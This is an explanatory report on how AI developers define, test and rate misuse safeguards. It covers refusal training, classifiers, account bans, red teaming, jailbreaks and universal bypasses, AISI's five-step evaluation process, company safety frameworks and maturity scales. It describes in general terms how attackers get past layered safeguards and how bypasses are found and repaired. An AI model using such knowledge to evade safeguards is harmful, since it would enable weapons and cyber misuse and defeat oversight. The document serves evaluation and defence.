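# How AI Developers Test Whether Their Misuse Safeguards Resist Attack and Recover

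## What misuse safeguards do, and what resisting and recovering mean

Misuse safeguards are the technical and access measures that AI developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of their models. Developers aim the strongest ones at severe harm, especially help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. They have the most options for safeguarding a hosted model, which runs on servers they control and which people use through an app or an application programming interface (API), the channel that connects other companies' software to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from a government body that tests advanced AI models, excludes measures against model theft.

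### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a user who wants help with a biological weapon asks a hosted model about one step of the work. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer with safeguards that they expect leading companies to use. We can follow the request through those safeguards.

The request goes through the account check first. Under "know your customer" rules, a practice that comes from banking, the developer ties each account to a real identity, so that a banned user has trouble opening another one. Actual checks are less consistent than in this hypothetical. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that model providers document, reports that OpenAI recommends customer checks to businesses that build on its models, but its platform does not enforce them. A request that arrives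 through another company's product may therefore have passed no identity check.

Input screening comes next. A classifier, a separate model that checks text or internal signals for harmful content, scores the request before the main model answers it. If the score is high enough, the system rejects the request and logs the incident.

A request that gets through reaches the main model. The developer has trained this model to refuse harmful requests, using examples of good refusals and ratings of its answers. This refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge intact, so someone who finds the right input can still get that knowledge out.

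If the model does answer, a second classifier checks the answer together with the request and can block it before the user sees it. *Beyond Training* reports that at Anthropic, classifiers on the company's servers can stop the output, and the customer's software receives a coded reason. Separate input and output classifiers are now standard for the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), although they add delay and use more computing power. The same paper presents probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its text, as a promising alternative.

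The last layers work over days or weeks. Monitoring a user's pattern of requests can reveal that they are gathering material for a weapon, even if no single request set off a filter. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* covers an actual case from September 2026, in which Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could, the company said, have supported weapons development.

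Each layer can also produce false positives, which are legitimate requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. They are common in biology because vaccine research and weapons research draw on much of the same knowledge. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The cut shows how much a developer can change safeguards on a model already in use, though it doesn't show that 85% of the old blocks were mistakes. Test results from before such a change apply only to the old safeguards.

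Developers layer safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses the common comparison to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice has holes that the slices behind it cover. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they miss the same requests. Suppose that an input classifier and an output classifier each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one request in a hundred gets past both. If the output classifier misses every request that the input classifier misses, the figure stays at one in ten and the second classifier adds nothing. Two classifiers trained on similar data could easily share blind spots, so testing has to cover the layers together as well as individually.

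### What counts as getting through

A jailbreak, or bypass, is an input or method that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks are narrow. They yield one answer or work on one kind of question, and the attacker has to start again for the next. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests in a domain. It worries developers far more because a weapons project raises many questions, and an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak can ask each new one with little extra effort.

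Studies differ on what counts as a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as a procedure that is automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, and that turns any question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. Other studies accept a method that works on most of a fixed list of questions, or one that yields partly useful answers. Readers can therefore learn little from a developer's report of "no universal jailbreak found" unless the developer also gives its cut-off.

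A red team is a group of people who look for jailbreaks on the developer's behalf. Clymer and colleagues define them as people with a paid or other incentive to show the developer, safely, that they can evade its safeguards. In current practice, automated attack programs do part of this work. Results vary a great deal with the model and the attacker. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that the success rate of attacks on safeguards had been falling but remained relatively high.

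### Sorting the safeguards

The AI Security Institute divides safeguards into three classes by what they are for, as part of a five-step process for evaluating them.

- System safeguards stop a person who already has access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Refusal training and both classifiers belong here.
- Access safeguards keep dangerous people out of the system altogether. Identity checks and account bans do this.
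- Maintenance safeguards keep the other two classes working over time. In Clymer and colleagues' example these include a jailbreak bounty, which pays outsiders who report a bypass, and a routine that retrains the model and its classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours.

Maintenance is the easiest of these to overlook because users never see it, but without it the other two become less effective as attackers learn and share their knowledge.

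The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, classifies safeguards differently. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers only biological misuse and groups measures under five functions. It also records which measures appeared in Forum members' published safety frameworks in July 2025.

| Function | Examples | Place in members' frameworks | Weakness |
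| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability limitation: keep dangerous knowledge out of the model | Filtering training data; "unlearning" after training | In some | Useful and dangerous biology overlap; modest effort may reverse unlearning |
| Behavioural alignment: shape how the model responds | Refusal training | In all | Jailbreaks get past it; further training can undo it |
| Detection and intervention: spot harmful use and act on it | Automated input and output monitoring; custom classifiers; abuse monitoring | Automated monitoring in all, the others in some | False positives; delay |
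| Access control: decide who may use what | Staged release; sanctions screening; identity verification | The first two in some; identity verification only experimental or proposed | Stolen identities; friction and loss of privacy for honest users |
| Ecosystem support: help others to defend | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Not rated | Depends on companies that the developer does not control |

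The Forum also sorts measures by whether they act on the model's own parameters (model level), on the software around it (system level), or in the wider world (societal level). It classes refusal training as a model-level measure, whereas the AI Security Institute calls it a system safeguard. A bigger difference is that the Forum's brief explicitly leaves out measures that protect safeguards from being bypassed, so it has no category that matches maintenance. The brief lists measures developers might install but includes little about what happens when one fails.

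### Why downloadable models are different

Most of the layers above work only when the developer runs the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run a copy on their own machine. Account checks and bans then no longer apply, and requests don't pass through classifiers on the developer's servers. Only the safeguards trained into the weights remain, and Bengio and colleagues explain that a user can weaken or remove these with further training.

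Publishing a model's weights hampers repair even more than prevention. When someone finds a bypass in a hosted model, the developer can change the system once and every user gets the fix. With published weights, the developer can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it, and malicious users have a strong reason to keep the old one. Websites can take the files down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

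This leaves developers of open-weight models with one chance, before release, and some use it. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI, which tested its open gpt-oss models by retraining them for harm and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed what developers of open-weight models publish about five kinds of safeguard and found little on most of them, with resistance to tampering notably absent.

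### Resistance and recovery

Resistance is how much skill, time and money an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. Recovery is how the developer responds to a successful attack, by detecting the bypass, limiting its harm, repairing the safeguard, and confirming that the repair works. The simplest measure of how well recovery went is the exposure window, the time from when the bypass first works until it stops working.

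A made-up example shows why resistance to attack and speed of recovery can't stand in for each other. Breaking system A takes 200 hours of skilled work, but its developer then needs six weeks to notice and close the bypass. Breaking system B takes 20 hours, but its developer closes each bypass within six hours. B is far easier for an attacker who wants an afternoon's worth of answers. An attacker who needs 120 hours of access has to break B twenty times, which takes 400 hours of work, but has to break A only once. The two systems require the same amount of work at 60 hours of access. Above that, B is better protected, even though it looked weaker in a red-team test.

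The arithmetic depends on every new break of B being as hard as the first. If the developer patches only the particular input it saw, a small variation may work the next day, which would erase B's advantage. The arithmetic also depends on the attacker needing continued access, because no repair can take back information the attacker already has. So recovery matters most against long projects and bypasses that spread to many users, and least where a single answer is enough to do the damage. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, so the threat they consider is a long project, against which fast repair helps a lot.

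The two aims can also conflict. The Forum points out that refusing a malicious request outright may push the user to try other approaches and make the misuse less visible. Some developers might therefore prefer to watch and intervene later, giving up some resistance for a better chance of detection. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly they detect the misuse.

### Why releases now depend on safeguards

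A developer can argue that its model is safe to release because the model lacks dangerous capabilities, or because safeguards prevent their misuse. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes the move from the first argument to the second, and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun saying their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

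In 2026, at least two of the four developers used firmer language. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said its most capable models had shown "capabilities that could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking such weapons. It also called its safeguards imperfect and acknowledged past bypasses, according to *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the filing.

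OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability in a tracked area such as biology or cybersecurity, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each new stage, and said that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its standards. That post is mainly about what models do on their own initiative, so it is weaker evidence about safeguards against misuse by users.

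If the safeguards fail, so does the argument for releasing the model. The company that wants to release it usually tests them itself. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that companies still do much of their safety testing internally, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all running their own evaluation frameworks. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It adds that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and do not cover the whole stack, which includes access controls and monitoring after release.

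## Stating the claim to be tested and gathering the evidence

Before testing its safeguards, a developer has to write down what result would count as failure. The claim "our safeguards are strong" can't be tested because it doesn't specify one. Suppose a red team gets past the safeguards after 40 hours. The developer can reply that few criminals would put in 40 hours of expert work. If the red team gets only two useful answers, the developer can reply that a weapon takes hundreds. Either reply may be right, but a developer that picks its standard after seeing the result will rarely fail.

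### What the claim has to name

The AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends that developers derive their safeguard requirements from their existing rules. For example, a usage policy may forbid users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, but this doesn't commit the developer to stopping them. AISI rewrites the rule as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from being able to carry out such attacks. It advises developers to also state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. To set up a trial, a tester also needs to know the attacker's resources and which version of the product is under attack.

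The harmful outcome is probably the hardest part of the claim to define. In a proposal for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic points out that some unlock only minor misbehaviour while others unlock a wide range of harmful outputs, and that no agreed framework exists for describing the difference. Each developer therefore has to choose its own cut-off.

It also helps to define the outcome by what the attacker ends up with. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a system that sends a request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, when a classifier detects restricted biology. A tester would record this as a failure if counting refusals and a success if counting classifier alarms, but neither count shows whether Opus 5's answer was useful to an attacker.

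What a claim means depends just as much on the attacker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, describes two kinds of attacker for chemical and biological weapons. The first is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The second is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Safeguards that hold off the first for months might hold off the second for only a week, so a claim without a specified attacker, budget or time limit could refer to either level of protection.

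Anthropic's policy also lets the company exempt trusted users from its classifiers. A red team working from an ordinary account learns nothing about those users' access. Finally, the developer should list its assumptions. It might assume that nobody has stolen the model and that the attacker has no ready-made bypass from someone else, though the second assumption can suddenly become false.

### One requirement through the five steps

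AISI set out its procedure in 2025 in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. It also published a short template of concrete questions for developers to work through. An example with an imaginary developer and made-up numbers can show how the five steps fit together.

In step one, the developer states its requirement. Whom must the safeguards stop, from getting what, and under which conditions? It writes:

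> A person with an undergraduate science degree, working alone for three months with $10,000 and ordinary paid accounts, must not get detailed, correct answers to more than 5 of 50 secret questions about making a known biological weapon.

Experts have picked the 50 questions to cover points where a beginner would get stuck. The developer adds the two assumptions above, about theft and ready-made bypasses.

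In step two, the developer lists the safeguards meant to meet this requirement: refusal training, two classifiers, bans for accounts that repeatedly trigger alarms, and payments to outsiders who report bypasses. Comparing the list with the requirement shows a gap, because a ban only works if the banned person can't come back, and $10,000 pays for a lot of new accounts. The developer therefore adds an identity check. AISI accepts that some details of such a plan are commercially sensitive and that not everyone involved needs to see them.

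In step three, the developer gathers evidence. It sends the system 1,000 undisguised harmful requests, and two get a harmful answer. It then hires an outside red team with more skill than the attacker described in the requirement, reasoning that if experts fail, a beginner should too. The best red teamer gets answers to 4 of the 50 questions in 150 hours. AISI considers third parties an important part of this step, either to gather evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.

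In step four, the developer schedules a new red-team round every six months, or sooner if someone reports a bypass or if the developer changes the classifiers or releases a more capable model.

Step five is the decision. AISI puts it after the reassessment plan because the developer has to justify that the safeguards meet the requirement now and will continue to meet it, so a good test result isn't enough without a plan to repeat the test.

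Our developer's result of 4 is below the limit of 5, but the evidence doesn't yet support the claim. The red team had 150 hours, while three months of full-time work comes to about 500. If the count was still rising when the time ran out, an expert would probably have passed the limit well before 500 hours. The developer can argue that a beginner works more slowly than an expert, but then it needs evidence of how much more slowly. It could pay for a longer test, or release the model only to vetted customers in the meantime. The second option changes the deployment, so it needs its own requirement.

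AISI also sees value in showing the justification to relevant third parties for criticism and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. In this example, an outside reader would need to see the hours as well as "4 of 50, below our limit" to notice the problem.

### What each kind of evidence can show

AISI's list of possible evidence includes red-teaming of single components or of all components together, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks that use AI. If a model is already in use, its developer can add observations from that use.

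| Evidence | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed test set: the same harmful requests every time | The safeguards catch familiar requests, and an update has not made them worse | How they hold up against someone who adapts |
| Automated attacks: a program varies requests until one works | The safeguards withstand many cheap variations | Attacks of a kind the program doesn't generate |
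| Test of one component | That layer rarely misses | Whether the other layers miss the same requests |
| Test of the whole system | The attackers in the test could not get through in the time they had | Which layer stopped them; what more time or skill would achieve |
| Deployment data | The developer catches some real misuse | Misuse that nobody noticed |

Figures from a fixed test set look exact and are easy to over-read. If the safeguards stop all 300 requests in a set, the true miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But this applies only to requests like those in the set, and attackers keep trying until something works rather than sending a random sample. Even if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

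Automated attacks come closer to this behaviour because they search for whatever works. A high success rate is a clear warning, but a low one may mean either that the safeguards are good or that the attack program is poor. The same is true of human red teams, which is a reason to report who attacked and for how long, along with the result.

Tests of the whole system reflect what an attacker faces, but they are slow. If a developer bans users only after weeks of suspicious requests, a test must last weeks to measure how much the bans help. The developer can save time by exempting the red team from bans, which makes the attack easier than a real one. This is a cautious way to test, as long as the developer discloses the exemption and doesn't credit the bans with extra protection it never measured.

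A strong layer can also hide a weak one. If the output classifier stops every attack, the developer learns little about the input classifier unless it later relaxes the output classifier to reduce false positives. So component tests are still worth running after the whole system has passed.

Deployment data is the only evidence in the table that comes from real attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven areas of harm that include biological misuse. Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. These cases show that people try to misuse the model and that monitoring catches some of them, but they can't show what share it catches, because nobody knows how many operations went unnoticed. A fall in detected cases could mean fewer attackers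 or worse detection.

Even with all five kinds of evidence, a developer still has to get from test results to a decision. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats this as an unsolved challenge and introduces the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. They follow the same five steps and try to turn red-team results into an estimate of risk.

### When a verdict expires

A verdict on safeguards applies only to the model and safeguards tested, and to what attackers knew at the time. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives examples of changes that can affect the verdict. A developer may start offering fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further. Outsiders may release new agent frameworks (software that lets a model carry out tasks over many steps) or discover new ways around safeguards. The developer controls when it offers fine-tuning,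 so it can test beforehand, but it has to watch for the other changes.

Each kind of event invalidates a different part of the claim. In the worked example, a bypass posted online contradicts the assumption that attackers have to find their own. Fine-tuning access changes the deployment. A more capable model changes what the cut-off means, because five of its answers may help an attacker more than five from the old model. The old test may now measure the wrong thing, so it makes sense to revisit the requirement before repeating the test.

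Developers also change the safeguards themselves. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) said that it would regularly update its classifiers with data from monitoring, bug bounties and red-teaming. These updates should improve the classifiers, but the versions in use may then differ from those that the red team attacked. Rerunning a fixed test set after each update is an easy way to check whether the classifiers have become less effective.

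Testing on a fixed schedule catches slow changes that no single event reveals, but the interval is hard to choose. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and said the delay had improved their quality. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Those evaluations measured what its models could do, but developers face the same tradeoff between recent and thorough results when they test safeguards.

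Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the state of its models on a date up to 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report covered the period up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) remarked that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

Anthropic commits to a separate risk analysis between reports when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, and for some models that it uses only internally. Discovering a serious new jailbreak does not trigger one. The company says it continually assesses jailbreaks through red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence, so its staff may learn quickly that a verdict no longer holds, but readers of the last report could wait months to find out.

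OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has its own timetable and covers models that fall under California's law on frontier AI and the EU AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. The second condition is close to AISI's idea of an event that calls for new tests. Blockport does not list a new bypass among the triggers.

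### What the developers' own frameworks require

By late 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed them against 65 weighted criteria. The study adds that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. Their exact wording therefore matters more than that of a voluntary document usually would.

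Anthropic comes fairly close to AISI's first step. In its policy, it names the attacker and the harm, and calls for a "strong argument" that using the model will not make individuals and fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This should include a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably" jailbreak. But Anthropic doesn't put a figure on "significantly" or say how many hours or answers would count as failure. It says it can't yet specify in detail which mitigations will be needed, and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

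One of Anthropic's commitments is easier to test. The company promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which filter inputs and outputs. A tester could run the same attacks against the old and new versions and compare the results. This would show whether the safeguards had become weaker, though not whether the first version was good enough for today's models and attackers.

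The bigger departure from AISI's procedure is in the decision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the "strong argument" has been a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for the less skilled attacker but doesn't guarantee it. Its reason is that a developer who pauses alone may let less careful competitors take the lead.

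Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, now decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether and how to deploy the model. They must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If the case for deployment rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report as well. Anthropic could therefore conclude that its safeguards fall short of the standard and still release the model. AISI's fifth step covers only whether the safeguards meet the requirement. Keeping that judgment separate from the weighing of benefits would let readers see which of the two determined the decision.

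OpenAI's rule for deploying High-capability models is stricter in form but vaguer about the test. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that leave the associated risks "sufficiently minimized" before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards this takes. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The meaning of "sufficiently" therefore depends on the judgement of people inside the company.

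The capability threshold is more concrete. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, confirms the company's earlier suspicion that Astra meets the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model at this level with suitable tools and access can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A tester can use this threshold to determine when OpenAI needs stronger safeguards, but to test those safeguards, someone still has to specify which users they must stop and how much effort they must withstand.

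The standard may also change. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk didn't rise. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework altogether in August 2026. Anyone comparing two of OpenAI's verdicts therefore needs to check which version of the rules applied to each.

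Both companies have committed to publishing evidence. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to release a Safeguards Report with each new model, describing the protections and assessing how well they work. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to list the safeguards on each model they cover and discuss their effectiveness, but does not prescribe which kinds of evidence to use. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside assessment of earlier models, credited OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, with a reasonable outline of their plans for handling biological misuse and decent supporting evidence.

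According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report also disclosed that the company first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run those classifiers on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy deviations like this one. For those eleven months, test results for the classifiers, however good, did not apply to the 133 million contractor conversations. A requirement that listed every route to the model would have given someone a reason to check the one contractors used.

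## Rating safeguards on maturity tiers

A requirement like the one in the worked example is either met or not met. Managers planning next year's safeguard work usually want a broader view, including which parts of the defence lag behind the rest. Some industries get this from a maturity assessment, which rates an organisation on an ordered scale. Each step, or maturity tier, describes how developed, consistent and well evidenced the organisation's safeguards are.

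### How an assessment runs

Assessors first choose dimensions to score separately, such as prevention and response. They then describe each tier by observable practices. For example, "staff review every flagged account within two days" is a better description than "strong monitoring", which almost any developer could claim, because an assessor can check it against the records.

The scale below is an invented example for misuse safeguards. Levels 2 and 3 also require the practices of the lower levels.

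| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention | Refusal training only | Classifiers on some products | Classifiers on every product | Outside red team attacks the whole system before each release |
| Detection | Nobody reviews flagged accounts | Staff review some of them | Staff review all of them within two days | Developer stages fake misuse to measure what its monitoring misses |
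| Access | Anyone can open an account and keep it | Developer bans abusive accounts | Users of the riskiest features prove their identity | Developer tests whether banned users can return |
| Response | Nobody has the job of repairing a bypass | Staff improvise a repair | Written procedure and a person on duty | Developer times each repair and tests variations of the bypass |
| Governance | No written requirement | Written requirement | A named manager can block a release | People outside the product team check the evidence |

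The assessors then collect evidence, such as procedures, logs and test reports, and give each dimension the highest level that the evidence supports. This takes judgement. Suppose a developer has a written procedure for repairing bypasses, but staff ignored it in three of the last ten logged cases. One assessor might award level 2 for response and another level 1, unless the rules specify how consistently staff must follow a procedure.

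The gaps are the practices that separate the current scores from the target. Ideally, the developer sets the target before it sees the scores, for the same reason it should fix a requirement before a red-team test. The target needn't be level 3 everywhere. A developer that offers its model only to forty vetted laboratories might accept level 1 for prevention, but one with millions of anonymous users shouldn't.

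Finding gaps is probably the most useful part of the method, and it doesn't need scores. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) compared the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 with the activities that a full risk-management programme would include. The gaps included pre-deployment reviews that depend on the results of risk assessments, and monitoring and incident response after deployment. The paper also noted that cybersecurity had a catalogue of about 1,000 detailed controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), while AI had no equivalent. Without such a catalogue, the designers of a scale have to decide for themselves what belongs at each level.

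### Where the method comes from

Maturity scales became popular in software engineering. The best known is Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which came out of Carnegie Mellon University and has five levels:

1. Initial: results are unpredictable and depend on individual effort.
2. Managed: each project plans and tracks its work.
3. Defined: the whole organisation follows shared standards.
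4. Quantitatively managed: the organisation uses measurements to control its processes.
5. Optimizing: it keeps improving them.

CMMI is based on the idea that organisations with reliable processes tend to make reliable products. This is less certain for safeguards, because attackers, unlike software bugs, adapt to the process that is supposed to catch them.

NIST (2024) describes four tiers for use with its Cybersecurity Framework: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. At Tier 2, an organisation is aware of its cybersecurity risks but has no organisation-wide approach to managing them. An organisation's leaders generally choose which tier it should meet, and staff then compare a profile of current practice with a target profile. Organisations may customise NIST's tier descriptions or write new ones. This makes the tiers easy to adapt to a hospital or a bank, but two organisations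 at Tier 3 may have met quite different standards. NIST advises organisations to use the tiers to guide their risk management, not replace it.

The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* has stricter scoring rules. It contains more than 350 practices in ten domains, such as incident response and access management. At level 0, an organisation doesn't perform the practices. At level 1, it performs the initial ones, though perhaps ad hoc. Level 2 adds documentation, adequate resources and more advanced practices. Level 3 adds policies, assigned responsibility, skilled staff and some tracking of whether the activities work.

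Under DOE's C2M2, an organisation can claim a level in a domain only if it has largely or fully implemented every practice at that level and all the levels below it. An organisation that has completed all the level 3 practices in a domain but skipped one at level 1 therefore scores 0. DOE rates the ten domains independently, so a company can be at level 3 for access management and level 1 for incident response.

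### Google's four levels and what replaced them

One major AI developer used to have a scale for misuse safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it in May of that year as part of a wider safety framework and said that it would keep working out which measures suited which capabilities. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* had four levels of "deployment mitigations", the company's term for safeguards on models in use:

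- Level 0 was the status quo, with safety training and filters against general misuse.
- Level 1 applied the full range of usual industry safeguards to a specific dangerous capability, with periodic red-teaming.
- Level 2 required a robustness target, which the developer set in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The developer could deploy the model only after showing that the safeguards met the target.
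- Level 3 called for high confidence that nobody could access the capability at all. Google described the technical options for achieving this as an open research problem.

A developer could reach level 1 by installing safeguards and testing them occasionally, but level 2 depended on how well the safeguards worked. Each developer chose its own target, so two models at level 2 could have had very different protection.

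Google also had a list of dangerous capability levels but didn't specify which safeguard level each one required. In *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued that without such a link, the company had not committed in advance to any safety practice. He also found "basically no details" in the safeguard levels. A DeepMind employee replied that the science was at an early stage, so the company preferred to try the framework out for a while and fix any issues.

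In February 2025, less than nine months after introducing the safeguard levels, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced them with a "more consistent procedure" for applying deployment mitigations. Under version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), every model that reaches a critical capability level goes through the same process. The developer builds safeguards and a safety case, a corporate governance body decides whether the case is adequate before general release, and the developer updates the case afterwards. Google derived this process from the old level 2, explaining that it was worth applying to every critical capability and extended naturally to risks that would have needed level 3.

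Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, centres the process on residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. It also covers some less severe biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Google doesn't require a safety case. When Google judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, it can consider how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how widely it will offer the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies' models already make available. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker protection, Google considers its own release less likely to add to the risk.

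This may be a reasonable way to decide on a release, but it makes the verdict harder to interpret as a rating of the safeguards. The verdict could improve because a competitor released a poorly protected model, even if Google's own safeguards hadn't changed, whereas a level on the 2024 scale would have stayed the same. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and outside readers have no level to compare across models.

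Google kept levels for protecting model weights from theft. It takes them from RAND, a research organisation that defines security levels by the kind of attacker they should withstand. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of concrete measures, because it expects the measures to change as research advances. Safeguards against misuse also change quickly, so a scale for them might last longer too if its levels were defined by type of attacker instead of by technique.

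### GovAI's proposal for safeguard levels

No maturity scale for misuse safeguards is in general use. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the GovAI report that found no agreed way to judge or compare safeguards, proposes steps towards one. Its seven recommendations fall under four principles.

- **Comparability (1 and 2).** Developers should report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often they wrongly block harmless requests. They should also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass.
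- **Deployment (3).** Developers should judge the safeguards separately for each major way they offer the model.
- **Change over time (4 and 5).** Developers should specify how their requirements become stricter as a model gives more biological help within a capability tier. They should also report how they reassess and update safeguards after new findings.
- **Legitimate science (6 and 7).** Developers should give vetted researchers trusted access as models become more scientifically capable, with extra oversight to compensate if this involves relaxing restrictions on the model.

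The second recommendation covers performance after a bypass because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. An attacker gains much less from such a jailbreak than from one that leaves the model fully capable. The fourth recommendation addresses a weakness of broad capability tiers. The same tier may include a model that has only just crossed a threshold and one far beyond it, although the more capable model could give an attacker much more help.

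The third would have helped with Anthropic's contractor conversations, which ran without the company's biological weapons classifiers for eleven months. A single rating for the model's safeguards would have hidden this gap, but a separate rating for contractor access would have started at or near zero.

GovAI also lists the questions that evaluators would need to answer about the full set of safeguards, and sketches how to combine the results into composite "safeguard levels". Readers could use a level to judge whether a deployment is adequately protected against a given type of attacker. This is closer to RAND's approach than to a checklist of practices. GovAI describes its proposed framework as preliminary, and the report has had extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

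SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and still answer safe ones, across three graduated domains of risk. The benchmark could supply the kind of shared figures that GovAI's first recommendation calls for, though they would have the limits of any fixed test set.

The research organisation FAR.AI takes a simpler approach in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests models against widely accessible jailbreaks. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a single bar that requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of these jailbreaks. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Several frontier models fall short of the standard, and robustness varies a lot between developers and between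 domains. A single bar can't distinguish a model that just passes from one that is far better, but it also prevents developers from offsetting a failure on known jailbreaks with good marks elsewhere.

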